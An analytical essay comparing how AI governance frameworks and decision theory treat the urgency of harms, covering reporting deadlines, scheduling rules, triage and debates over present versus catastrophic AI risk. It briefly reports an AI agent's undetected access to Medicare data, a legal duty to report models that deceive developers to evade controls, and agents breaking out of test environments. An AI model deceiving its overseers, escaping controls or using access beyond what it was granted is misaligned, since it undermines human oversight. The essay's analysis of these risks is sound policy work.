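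This is clearer than "instantaneous or irremediable" because it separates speed from irreversibility. It also defines velocity relative to the response and includes cascades, so a harm gets more weight if it causes later ones. Slow and repairable harms can still qualify. Manipulation is on the compulsory list, so a company that signs the Code can't exclude it for having gradual effects.

The Code is flexible, but it doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get, so two companies could examine the same slow harm, agree that it is reversible, and still disagree about whether it is systemic. OpenAI's criterion gives a definite answer once people agree on the facts.

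### How soon companies have to report

The Code also sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents involving their models to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets deadlines for developers of the most advanced models.

| Rules | Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
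| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Any "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

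The EU deadlines make more sense as a rough guide to how much harm a delay could add than as a ranking of severity, since a company has five times as long to report a death as to report a broken power grid. A failed grid can disable hospitals and water pumps, and a thief who steals a model's weights can use them immediately. If a harm doubles every 3 days, it grows about 1.6-fold in 2 days and 32-fold in 15.

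The EU Code sorts incidents mainly by what has already happened, while California's 24-hour rule depends on what could happen next. Suppose an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers and might switch off life-support machines, but nobody has died. In California, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Under the EU Code it would probably have five days, because the incident so far is only a cybersecurity breach. If a person had died and no danger remained, the company would have ten days under the EU Code and 15 in California. California's 24-hour rule is therefore closer to urgency in the sense of the harm that delay would cause.

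The EU's approach is easier to apply, however. A company can usually tell whether someone has died, but it has to judge whether a risk is imminent, and it may be tempted to decide that it isn't. A regulator could combine the two approaches by keeping the EU's categories and adding a 24-hour deadline for any incident in which lives are still in danger.

California's definition of a critical safety incident also includes one type of warning sign. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if it has hurt nobody. (Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.) Officials could therefore learn of some dangers before anyone is hurt, which wouldn't happen under a rule that covers only completed harms.

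Reporting deadlines shorten only the time between discovery and reporting, because in both sets of rules they begin when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. If a five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, leaving aside whether either set of rules covered it, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, since it had found its agent's access by 12 August. That is 24 days before it told Services Australia. But the deadline would not have shortened the roughly 54 days before OpenAI found the access. A shorter deadline could also give a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents.

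Reporting an AI incident also requires someone ready to receive the report. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to report "within the required deadlines", but countries without such arrangements may not have set any deadlines.

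### Harm from a single incident

California's law also defines catastrophic risk partly by how the harm unfolds. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses similar figures. The company's Preparedness Framework sets much higher thresholds, starting at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars.

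The words "single incident" exclude many harms that build up through small events. If criminals used one AI model for 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. In practice, slow harms are the most likely to consist of many small events, but the rule isn't strictly about speed, because the criminals might commit all the frauds in a week. Meta avoids the problem for fraud by treating large losses from mass scams as one catastrophic outcome, even though the victims lose their money separately.

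None of these frameworks gives speed a score, unlike the business formulas that add or multiply by velocity. They use it in the following ways:

| Framework | Entry condition | Score | Choice of response | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework | Harm must be immediate or irremediable | None | Not based on speed of harm | None based on speed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Harm must be immediate or irremediable | None | Halt development if AI research speeds up fivefold and no safeguard standard exists | None based on speed |
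| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No speed test, but damage thresholds refer to a single incident | None | Not based on speed of harm | Follows the law |
| World Internet Conference | None | None, only qualitative comparison | Depends on urgency and consequences | None |
| EU Code of Practice | High velocity can help a risk qualify but isn't required | None | Not based on speed alone | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
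| California's SB 53 | Damage must come from a single incident | None | Not based on speed | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, otherwise 15 days |

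## What a case for urgency has to show

A harm can be immediate, fast or permanent without being the one to work on first. Its urgency, in the sense of the cost of delay, depends on what people would lose by starting on a remedy later:

cost of delay = value of acting now − value of acting one period later

Delay can do damage because the harm continues in the meantime or because the remedy then comes too late. People often think of only one of these. In the online forum post *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?*, jackchang110 (2023) suggested that work on animal welfare could wait 500 years, whereas work on AI safety and biological risks could not. Another contributor objected that "urgency" was the wrong word, given how many farm animals are suffering now. The chance to help animals may well still exist in 500 years, but each year of waiting adds a year of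 suffering, which any estimate of the harm from delay has to include.

A decision can also be extremely important but hardly urgent. Ord told Fitch that once humanity was safe from existential catastrophe, it could spend centuries deciding what to do with its future, even though he thinks wrong answers could waste some of humanity's potential.

### Two projects and one team

Suppose a team has two year-long projects and can do only one at a time. Project E stops a present harm that causes a loss of 10 a year. Project L cuts the chance of a disaster from 5% to 3%. The disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 midway through year 7, so L reduces the expected loss by 2% × 1,000 = 20, provided it takes effect before then.

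If the team does L first, the present harm continues for another year, which costs 10. If it does E first, L takes effect a year later. Whether that matters depends on how long L needs to start working once the team has finished it:

| Time L needs after completion | L takes effect if done first | L takes effect if done second | Cost of delaying L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | End of year 4, in time | End of year 5, in time | 0 |
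| 5 years | End of year 6, in time | End of year 7, too late | 20 |
| 6 years | End of year 7, too late | End of year 8, too late | 0 |

If L needs 3 years, the team should do E first, because nothing is lost by delaying L. If L needs 5 years, doing E first saves 10 but loses 20, so the team should do L first even though its harm comes more than six years later. If L needs 6 years, it is too late for L, and the team should do only E. A cost of delay of zero can therefore mean either that there is enough time to wait or that it is too late to act.

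A contributor to jackchang110's discussion gives an everyday version of the 3-year case. A student has a quiz on Monday worth 10% of her grade and an exam on Friday worth 20%, on different material. She should study for the quiz first, although the exam matters more, because she can still prepare well for the exam from Tuesday to Thursday.

The team may not know how long L needs. Suppose it needs 5 years with probability p and 3 years otherwise. Doing E first then has an expected loss of 20p, while doing L first loses 10 either way, so L should go first if p is above 50%. When p is exactly 50%, both orders lose 10 on average. If the team found out beforehand how long L needs, it would lose 10 half the time and nothing the other half, which reduces the average loss to 5. A quick investigation might therefore be better than arguing about which harm is more urgent.

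### What the comparison needs

The example gives a clear answer because it supplies facts that most arguments about urgency leave out. Changing one of them can reverse the order. In each row below, everything else stays as it was in the case where L needs 5 years:

| Change | Cost of delaying E | Cost of delaying L | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | L |
| L needs 3 years to take effect | 10 | 0 | E |
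| The disaster, if it comes, is equally likely in each of the next 20 years | 10 | 1 | E |
| By next year, better tools cut the time L needs to 4 years | 10 | 0 | E |
| Another year of the present harm adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of the disaster | 25 | 20 | E |
| There is a 60% chance that others would do L's job in time | 10 | 8 | E |
| A second team is free to do L | None, since both start now | None, since both start now | Both |

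The changes all favour E only because the original case favours L. If there were also a 60% chance that somebody else was about to stop the present harm, for instance, the expected loss from delaying E would be only 4, and L would go first again. An advocate who allows for other people's help with one harm has to allow for it with the other too.

The example also assumes that both losses are measured in the same unit. If E's loss were 10 deaths and L's were $20 million, the team would have to decide how much money to count for a death, and L would go first only if that amount were less than $2 million. Many disputes about urgency are about this kind of conversion, so more accurate dates for the harms won't settle them.

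The effect of a delay depends heavily on whether the date of onset is known. When the team knew that the disaster would come in year 7, a year's delay lost the whole saving of 20. When the disaster is equally likely in any of 20 years, L saves 14 on average if the team does it first and 13 if it does it second. The difference is small because a year's delay matters only if the disaster falls in one particular year. Showing that a harm could come at any time therefore gives a reason to act, but often a fairly weak one for acting this year.

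The best remedy can also depend on when the harm occurs. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change, where large effects within the next decade would probably come more from unforeseen feedbacks than from the slow build-up of warming. A planner may have to treat early and late versions of the same risk as separate problems, each with its own probability and best remedy.

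The two actions may not compete for the same people or money, which is easy to overlook. The chemist who tests the town's water can't strengthen the dam, and an engineer who specialises in dams may be little use at the waterworks. If the council also pays for the two jobs from separate budgets, ranking the harms against each other changes nothing, so anyone who wants money moved from one problem to the other needs to show that it can be moved.

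### When something urgent always comes up

Comparing this year with next year can mislead a team that will be just as busy next year. Suppose that E is the first of many emergencies rather than a lasting harm. A new one comes every year, and the team can prevent a loss of 10 by spending that year on it. The disaster is again equally likely to come in any of the 20 years, so L is worth 14 now and 1 less for each year of delay.

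The team should do L now, even though that means missing an emergency, because L is worth 14 and dealing with the emergency is worth 10. The team will miss one emergency whenever it does L, so postponing L doesn't avoid that loss, and it lowers L's value by 1 each year. After four years, L would be worth no more than an emergency. If the team instead compares the loss of 10 from ignoring the emergency with the loss of 1 from delaying L, it will choose the emergency every year and never do L.

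So the team should weigh what it loses by delaying L against what it gains. The gain is 10 if E is a single job that will be finished next year, but zero if another E will take its place. Organisations that deal with a constant stream of small crises can mistakenly put off work like L for years, while each week's choice seems sound to them.

### Earliest deadline first

A simple rule for such choices, studied in factory and computer scheduling, is to do the job with the earliest deadline first. In 1955 James Jackson proved that this order keeps the worst delay on a single machine as short as possible, so it finishes every job on time if any order can. C. L. Liu and James Layland showed in 1973 that a similar rule works for a computer that can switch between tasks as they arrive.

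The deadline here is the date by which a job must be finished, not the latest date to start it. The rule therefore puts the 1-year remedy described earlier before the 18-year one, and the team completes both in time.

The rule can fail badly when there is too much to do. Suppose one job takes two years and is due at the end of year 2. Three others take a year each and are due after 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 years. A team that works through them by deadline finishes the long job on time and each of the others half a year late. If it skipped the long job, it would finish the other three early.

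In J. Michael Moore's 1968 correction, the planner goes through the jobs in order of deadline and, whenever one would be late, drops the longest job chosen so far. This maximizes the number of jobs done on time. But it treats all jobs as equally valuable, so it could drop a long project that would save a thousand lives to fit in two short ones that would save ten.

Harms that are already happening don't fit the rule, because they have no deadline. If L needs 3 years to take effect, the team has to finish it within 3.5 years, while E does some good however late it is finished. A planner who puts the only job with a deadline first will start with L and lose 10 without gaining anything.

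Continuing harms call for a different rule, which Wayne Smith proved in 1956. It ranks jobs by the loss each year of delay causes, divided by the time the job takes, and puts the highest result first. Suppose one repair takes a year and stops a loss of 10 a year, while another takes three years and stops a loss of 12 a year. Doing the long repair first makes the short one wait three years, which adds a loss of 30. Doing the short one first makes the long one wait a year, which adds a loss of 12. The short repair should therefore go first, although it stops a smaller yearly loss. Smith's rule assumes that each year of waiting adds the same loss, so it in turn fails for L, where waiting causes no loss until a particular year, when the whole loss occurs.

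### Urgency and benefit in medical triage

Triage, the sorting of patients when there are too many to treat at once, shows what happens when people rank by time alone. Suppose three patients will die without surgery, each operation takes an hour, and there is one surgeon:

| Patient | Time left without surgery | Chance of survival if surgery starts now | Chance if it starts in an hour | Cost of an hour's delay |
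|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe head injury | 30 minutes | 5% | 0% | 0.05 lives |
| Internal bleeding | 2 hours | 80% | 20% | 0.60 lives |
| Abdominal wound | 1 day | 95% | 94% | 0.01 lives |

If the surgeon starts with the patient who has the least time left, about 1.2 patients survive on average. Starting with the patient who would benefit most does no better, because the bleeding patient then has to wait for someone who could easily have waited. The patient with the abdominal wound still has a 93% chance of survival after two hours. If the surgeon treats the bleeding first and the abdominal wound second, about 1.7 patients survive on average.

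Many triage systems for large disasters have a group for patients who are very unlikely to survive with the resources at hand. Staff treat them after others whose lives they can save. Patients in this group have the least time, but treating them sooner would do little to help them. Who belongs in the group depends on the resources available. A patient with a head injury who is placed there when only one surgeon is available would get an operation at once if a second were free.

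Allocating donated livers involves a similar choice. Since 2002, the United States has mainly ranked adult patients by how likely they are to die within three months without a transplant. Since 2018, Britain has ranked most adults by how much longer they could expect to live with a transplant than without one, counting only the next five years. A patient close to death who would probably not survive long after the operation can therefore rank high in the American system and lower in the British one. A weakness of the British measure is that it gives young patients no credit for the decades they might gain after the fifth year.

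### Soon, sudden and sharp

In *The Precipice*, Ord advises giving more attention to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. "Sudden" means the damage unfolds quickly, and "sharp" means smaller disasters are unlikely to come first as a warning. A contributor to jackchang110's discussion quotes his three reasons for prioritizing risks that are soon. First, later risks "can be dealt with later". Second, later risks will probably get more resources, as humanity grows more powerful and more people take the danger seriously. Third, people can see more clearly what to do about a risk that is close, while early work on a distant one is more likely to be misdirected.

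These reasons are predictions about how much good the work would do now and how much it would do later, which is what the cost of delay measures. None of them depends on earliness mattering in itself. The predictions are reasonable for many pairs of risks, but they fail where the later risk needs long preparation. L's disaster comes in year 7, but if work on L needs 5 years to take effect, work begun after year 2 will be too late.

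The reason for using "sudden" and "sharp" as criteria is that slow harms and early warnings give the public and governments more chance to react. Analysts should include this chance to react in the estimate of residual loss and not count it again.

The same problem comes up with importance, tractability and neglectedness, which together are meant to estimate how much good an extra dollar or person would do. One contributor to the discussion argues that urgency should be a rule of thumb for finding promising problems, not a fourth factor. The three factors already multiply to the right unit, so adding a fourth would require a matching change in one of the others. Another contributor replies that all three factors can vary with time, so people should compare how much good a dollar would do this year with how much it would do next year. I think that is the better way to include urgency, because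 it doesn't need a new factor.

A related proposal, in a reply to *How to factor urgency when comparing problems*, is to count the resources a problem will get in future when judging how neglected it is. If others will later work on a problem that can wait, it is less neglected than it looks today. This accounts well for the effect of other people's work, but a planner would still have to add the losses from a harm that continues until they start.

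Another rule from jackchang110's discussion uses "stickiness", the yearly rate at which a problem would grow or shrink if nobody new worked on it. The contributor who proposed it gives global poverty as an example of a shrinking problem and the suffering of farm animals as a growing one. The rule makes sense for plans covering 50 years or more, which is its intended use, but it is a poor guide to what to do this year. Suppose one problem causes a loss of 100 this year and shrinks by 5% a year, while another causes a loss of 10 and grows by 5%. Delaying a permanent solution by a year adds a loss of 100 if the problem is the shrinking one, but only 10 if it is the growing one. The growing problem would take about 23 years to become the larger one.

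### The case for waiting

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives the fullest argument for putting off some work. Ord compares our view of the future to nearsightedness because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see its shape. Someone who spends a decade trying to make AI safer might later find that AI was not the main danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that regulation would have been more useful, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done when he was writing could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

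People may also have more resources later. An hour's pay invested at a few per cent a year could buy two hours of work after two or three decades. Future workers may have better tools, and people with more training or political influence can achieve things that today's volunteers can't.

This doesn't support doing nothing in the meantime. Ord argues that some kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen, because their effects build up:

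- Changing course helps more if it happens early. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, every year it continues wastes more of their effort.
- Education and better organisation improve all the work that comes after them.
- Recruiting people can multiply the work available later. Ord thinks an early hour spent this way could well produce a hundred hours of work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
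- Some research has to happen in stages, as a builder has to finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. Extra people can't shorten it much, so it has to begin early enough. Ord is least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

He therefore recommended more work on direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and more direct research on particular risks after that. *The Precipice* gives similar advice. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord writes in the book that early action "has more power, but less accuracy", and that people who act far in advance should usually build knowledge and capacity.

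The advice depends on having enough time. When Ord wrote the 2014 essay, a survey of 174 experts had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and at 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. The decade he set aside for preparation has now passed, so his schedule supports more direct work today.

Waiting also relies on later people to act. Suppose a fund for preventing a disaster grows by 4% a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that the disaster comes first or that new managers spend the money on something else. The fund's expected usefulness then falls by about 1% a year (1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988). Later people may also reason the same way and put off the problem again. People who argue for waiting make a much stronger case if they state what they are waiting to learn and when they will stop waiting.

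### Why early risks may need more work

Ord later added a note to his essay crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt with a reason for direct work that the essay had missed. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer work on risks that might come early. If a risk comes soon, only people working today can reduce it. If it comes in 50 years, many others will have worked on it by then, so one more person adds less.

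He illustrates this with AI, comparing a "soon" case, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" case, in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. For a problem of very uncertain difficulty, he assumes that each doubling of the work adds about the same chance of success. Going from 1 unit of work to 2 then helps as much as going from 10 to 20, and an extra unit is worth ten times as much in the smaller effort. The value of an extra unit of work on the soon case, relative to the later case, is

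relative value = relative probability × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work on later case / total work on soon case)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare the soon case with the later one. Their median estimates were that the soon case was 0.22 times as likely, that today's work was 1.5 times as useful for it, and that the later case would get 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the soon case was worth about three times as much, even though that case was less likely.

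That calculation assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, work does attract more work and grows exponentially in each case, so adding 1% to the work done so far adds 1% to the total at every later date. This growth makes up for the longer wait, so the comparison depends only on the probabilities and on how much work people had already done on each case. The median estimate was that the later case had received 3 times as much. The value of work on the earlier case relative to the later one is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

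Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes only that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the models weakly suggest doing more about the soon case.

Even this depends on a few guesses, since each median comes from only five to eight people. Taking all the lowest estimates for the first model would make work on the later case about eight times as valuable as work on the soon case, while taking all the highest would make work on the soon case about 150 times as valuable. The assumption about diminishing returns matters just as much. If the value of an extra unit of work fell only with the square root of the total work, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2, and the two cases would be almost equal. If returns didn't diminish at all, work on the later case would be three times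 as valuable. Cotton-Barratt notes that his models' results depend heavily on this assumption.

His argument also gives priority to neglected risks, and early risks are not always neglected. If 1,000 people have worked for a decade on a danger expected in five years, and continue until it arrives, it will have received 15,000 years of work. If 100 people work on a danger expected in 50 years, it will have received 5,000 by then. If the two are otherwise alike, an extra year of work adds three times as much to the chance of solving the distant problem as to the chance of solving the near one.

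Cotton-Barratt's point can still change Ord's advice considerably. Ord suggests that an hour of direct work on a late risk is worth a tenth as much now as later. For an early risk, we can assume that an hour now is fully useful and an hour saved for later is worth nothing. If the chance of success per hour were the same in both cases, working now would be better only if an early risk were more than about 47% likely. If an early risk would get a tenth as much work in total, each hour on it would be worth ten times as much, and the threshold would fall to about 8%.

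### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord has since applied both ideas to the uncertain date of transformative AI in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% chance that it was between 3 and 100 years away when he wrote. He thinks people can't wait until the date becomes clear, because by then it will probably be too late for anything except hasty measures.

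He recommends that governments, universities and charities prepare more for an early date than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may be focusing too much on an early date and neglecting work that takes more than five years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from first plan to real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. That answers the objection that it is too late to write one, but it doesn't show whether the book is urgent. On Ord's figures, the chance of transformative AI rises by about 30 percentage points between 2031 and 2038, or roughly 4 points a year. Starting the book a year later would therefore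 lower its expected value from about 80% to 76%. The writer could reasonably spend that year on other work if delaying that work would lose more value than delaying the book.

For most projects with a long lead time and an uncertain deadline, starting eventually matters a great deal, but a delay of one year matters fairly little. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes first. He also accepts that direct work on AI safety and governance may be more neglected now than it will be later, which in some cases matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

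One reader of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong agrees that AI could arrive at a wide range of dates but still thinks most people should focus on the early ones. The reader is most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the work should aim to improve the long-term future, and that such work has more influence if AI comes late. Both sides can accept the same probabilities but disagree about how much a year of work would achieve in each case, which a better forecast of the date would not resolve.

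## Present AI harms, future AI catastrophe and climate change compared

In public debate over AI, people often disagree about what to do first. Some want to deal with AI's present harms before worrying about a future catastrophe. Others would put the catastrophe first because it may be close. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI might be more urgent than climate change. Establishing any of these claims requires not only a date but also an estimate of the harm a year's delay would do on each side, and a reason to think that the two kinds of work compete.

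### What "near-term" and "long-term" combine

People often call the two camps in the AI debate "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that these labels mix four questions: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), when it affects society (impacts), how well people understand the problem (certainty) and how large the harm could be (extremity). Some writers define each label by a different question. One calls an issue near-term if society is grappling with it today, but long-term if it would arise only with much more advanced AI, so a problem that today's AI will cause in ten years fits neither label.

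The four answers often don't line up. The entries below are rough judgements:

| Problem | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that rejects qualified women | Today's AI | Now, though lost careers could widen inequality for decades | High | Many people, moderate harm to each |
| Loss of privacy as companies collect more data | Today's AI | Now and for decades | Medium | Hard to measure |
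| AI that escapes human control | Much more advanced AI | Unknown | Low | Could be human extinction |

The labels can also make people misread each other. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and used it against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that such AI could threaten humanity. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't require superhuman AI to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom's real disagreement was about how important and useful it was to work on the problem at the time.

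When someone says "near-term problems first", we should ask which of the four they mean. If they mean certainty or extremity, the estimates of probability and severity should already include it.

### How often people argue from timing

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has featured long interviews with many leading figures in the field. A September 2026 revision sorts the arguments about human extinction into five themes. One theme, priority and urgency, contains 19 of the 101 optimistic arguments and 13 of the 115 pessimistic ones, about 15% of the total.

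Few of these are strictly about dates. Two say that the danger is too distant to be a priority now. Five say that other dangers, such as climate change and nuclear weapons, should get resources first, and four say that fear of doom leads to harmful rules or draws attention away from more concrete concerns. Among the pessimists, six blame complacency for delaying safety work, and three warn that people would get no second chance.

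Claims about the pace of AI are more common under another theme, where guests on the podcast claim in ten optimistic arguments that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and in nine pessimistic ones that AI is advancing faster than safety work. Guests often say how soon they expect advanced AI, but rarely explain what should follow for priorities. They do explain it in the two "too distant" arguments: if the danger is centuries away, work today will probably not affect it, and later people will be better placed to act. The argument that little is lost by waiting is reasonable if the date is right.

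These counts are too small to support fine comparisons. They come from a single show, and about 88% of its guests are men. The language models also had to fill in unstated steps in nearly all the arguments that Truong and colleagues first analysed.

### "Present harms first"

Nature's well-known June 2023 editorial is titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, but its two objections to doomsday talk have little to do with time. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful AI drives countries to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

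If the editors were right, people should talk about AI differently, but we still couldn't tell whether spending money on fixing biased software would prevent more harm than spending it on keeping future AI under control. One of the editors' own reasons also concerned a future catastrophe. They feared that an arms race in AI weapons would make a disastrous war more likely.

Other critics made similar arguments that spring. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's general warnings about AI by stressing that its present risks are "real and here now". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) warns that a focus on extinction could worsen harms that are more likely. The rules against rogue AI that industry leaders had called for could give those same leaders more power. This objection is useful because it identifies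 a harm that a particular measure could cause. For example, a licence that only three companies can afford might make a catastrophe less likely but give those companies far too much influence. The objection wouldn't apply to publicly funded safety research.

Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* partly as a reply to Nature. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Wrongly dismissing a threat to all of humanity would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously, so the heavier burden of proof falls on those who dismiss it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Some leading AI scientists think the danger is real, and Price argues that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to rule it out with anywhere near that much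 confidence.

This is a good answer to anyone who says people should stop talking about catastrophe. It doesn't show that catastrophe should come first, because a risk can easily deserve some attention even if spending the next million on it would be a poor use of money. Price doesn't claim to show that catastrophe should come first, and he recommends that one community work on both kinds of risk.

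*Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, a 2025 article from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes a more careful case for "present harms first". It advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks "for the time being", because resources are limited. It also recommends that policymakers understand the existential threat as AI becomes more general. The article therefore treats the priority as temporary, and it supports one of the conditions for a comparative case, that work on urgent risks competes with work on existential ones.

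The advice assumes that most work on existential risk can wait without much loss. To check this, we would need to know how long that work takes and what sign would show that it could wait no longer. A government could choose the sign in advance, such as the development of an AI system that can do most AI research by itself.

One clear advantage of addressing present harms is that people can find out whether a remedy works. A regulator who makes a company fix its hiring software can compare rejection rates before the fix and a year later. Researchers who try to prevent a future loss of control over AI may never learn whether they made a difference. But quick feedback doesn't show how much harm a year's delay would add, and comparing the risks requires that figure for present harms as well as future ones.

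### Measures that help with both

Sometimes the same work can reduce both present and future harms, so nobody has to choose between them. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 TIME article by Brauner and Chan, argues that people should discuss both kinds of harm and that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. An essay in Noema similarly points out that a flawed and fairly simple AI system could cause a catastrophe if a government connected it to nuclear weapons, so making today's systems reliable also reduces a much larger danger.

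A planner who first chose the more urgent harm and then looked for the best measure against it could miss worthwhile measures that address other harms. Similarly, a planner who looked only at the highest-ranked risk would build a flood wall but not buy a generator for the hospital.

Rules that make companies report accidents could help with both present AI harms and future AI catastrophe, but not every measure would. Checking hiring software for bias, for example, would probably do little to stop a much more capable system from escaping human control.

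### "AI catastrophe first, because it may be close"

In 2026 an open letter from employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist also expressed urgency. Both make most sense as claims that preparation couldn't wait because it takes time. A government that wants to be able to slow AI has to arrange inspections and agreements before it needs them, so there is reason to start even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. The case would be stronger with an estimate of how long the arrangements would take.

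In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who are critics of such scepticism, respond to people who think superintelligence is too far off to worry about. They say safety methods might take even longer to develop than superintelligence. That is possible, but someone could say the same about any distant danger, so the claim needs evidence about how long the particular safety work would take.

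Sceptics have argued that early work on AI safety would be useless. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. One reply is that people are already spending heavily to build more capable AI, which is more like moving everyone to Mars without planning what they will breathe. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that proposing specific safety mechanisms so early was like designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His objection is weaker now because researchers can study AI agents that have already broken out of their test environments, although the most dangerous future systems may behave differently.

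Ord's *Broad Timelines*, also from 2026, supports more of the conditions. He gives probabilities for different dates and considers how long projects take and how much work other people will do. But he forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which isn't the same as forecasting a catastrophe, and we can't tell from an estimate of its arrival how much safety work would help.

How much a safety programme would reduce the risk can decide the ranking. Ord's figures put the chance that transformative AI arrives in any one year in the early 2030s at about 4%. Suppose, with made-up figures for the rest, that it would then have a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a safety programme would cut this to 9.9%. If delaying the programme by a year leaves one such year uncovered, the delay adds 0.04 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 320,000 expected deaths. If the programme would only cut the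 chance to 9.9999%, the delay adds 320. A present harm that kills 500 people a year would therefore rank far below AI catastrophe in the first case and above it in the second.

Nobody can measure the difference between those two programmes, which also limits one of Price's replies. Some people object that if tiny probabilities of enormous disasters matter, they could justify almost any precaution. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true, but one programme might still change that probability only by a tiny amount.

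### Forecast dates and lead times

Forecasts of advanced AI differ partly because they describe different events. Ord's median of 2038 is for transformative AI, which he defines by its power and its effect on the pace of research. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined forecast was an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two events should be close together.

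The date for tasks was 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier, so the forecast changed by 13 years in a single year. The 2023 answers are old for a fast-moving field, and they are useful here mainly as a warning that a question's wording can affect the answers.

Even a precise date wouldn't tell us when to start. The table subtracts three lead times from four possible dates:

| Date of advanced AI | Latest start, 2-year project | Latest start, 10-year project | Latest start, 25-year project |
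|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 (Ord puts the chance of arrival by then at about one in five) | 2029 | 2021 | 2006 |
| 2038 (Ord's median) | 2036 | 2028 | 2013 |
| 2047 (survey, every task) | 2045 | 2037 | 2022 |
| 2116 (survey, every occupation) | 2114 | 2106 | 2091 |

A ten-year project to prepare for AI that arrives in 2038 has to start by 2028, a year earlier than a two-year project to prepare for AI that arrives in 2031.

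Where the table gives a year in the past, a project started now would miss the forecast date, but it could still be worth starting because the forecast might be wrong. A median is a poor deadline for the same reason. On Ord's figures, a ten-year project that starts in 2028 has only an even chance of finishing before transformative AI. Starting in 2026 would raise that to nearly 60%.

### Hinton's comparison with climate change

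Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told Reuters that month that he didn't want to devalue climate change, which he called a huge risk, but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He reasoned that people know they have to stop burning carbon to deal with climate change, while nobody knows what to do about AI. He also thought the danger from AI was close enough to justify putting a lot of resources into working out what to do.

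The lack of a known remedy can be a reason for or against treating a problem as urgent. If finding a remedy takes decades, people need to start early, and they might learn a great deal from a small research budget. But money may achieve less where nobody knows how to use it. Hinton's point that AI risk has no known remedy is therefore a better argument for early research on AI than for moving money away from a problem with a known remedy.

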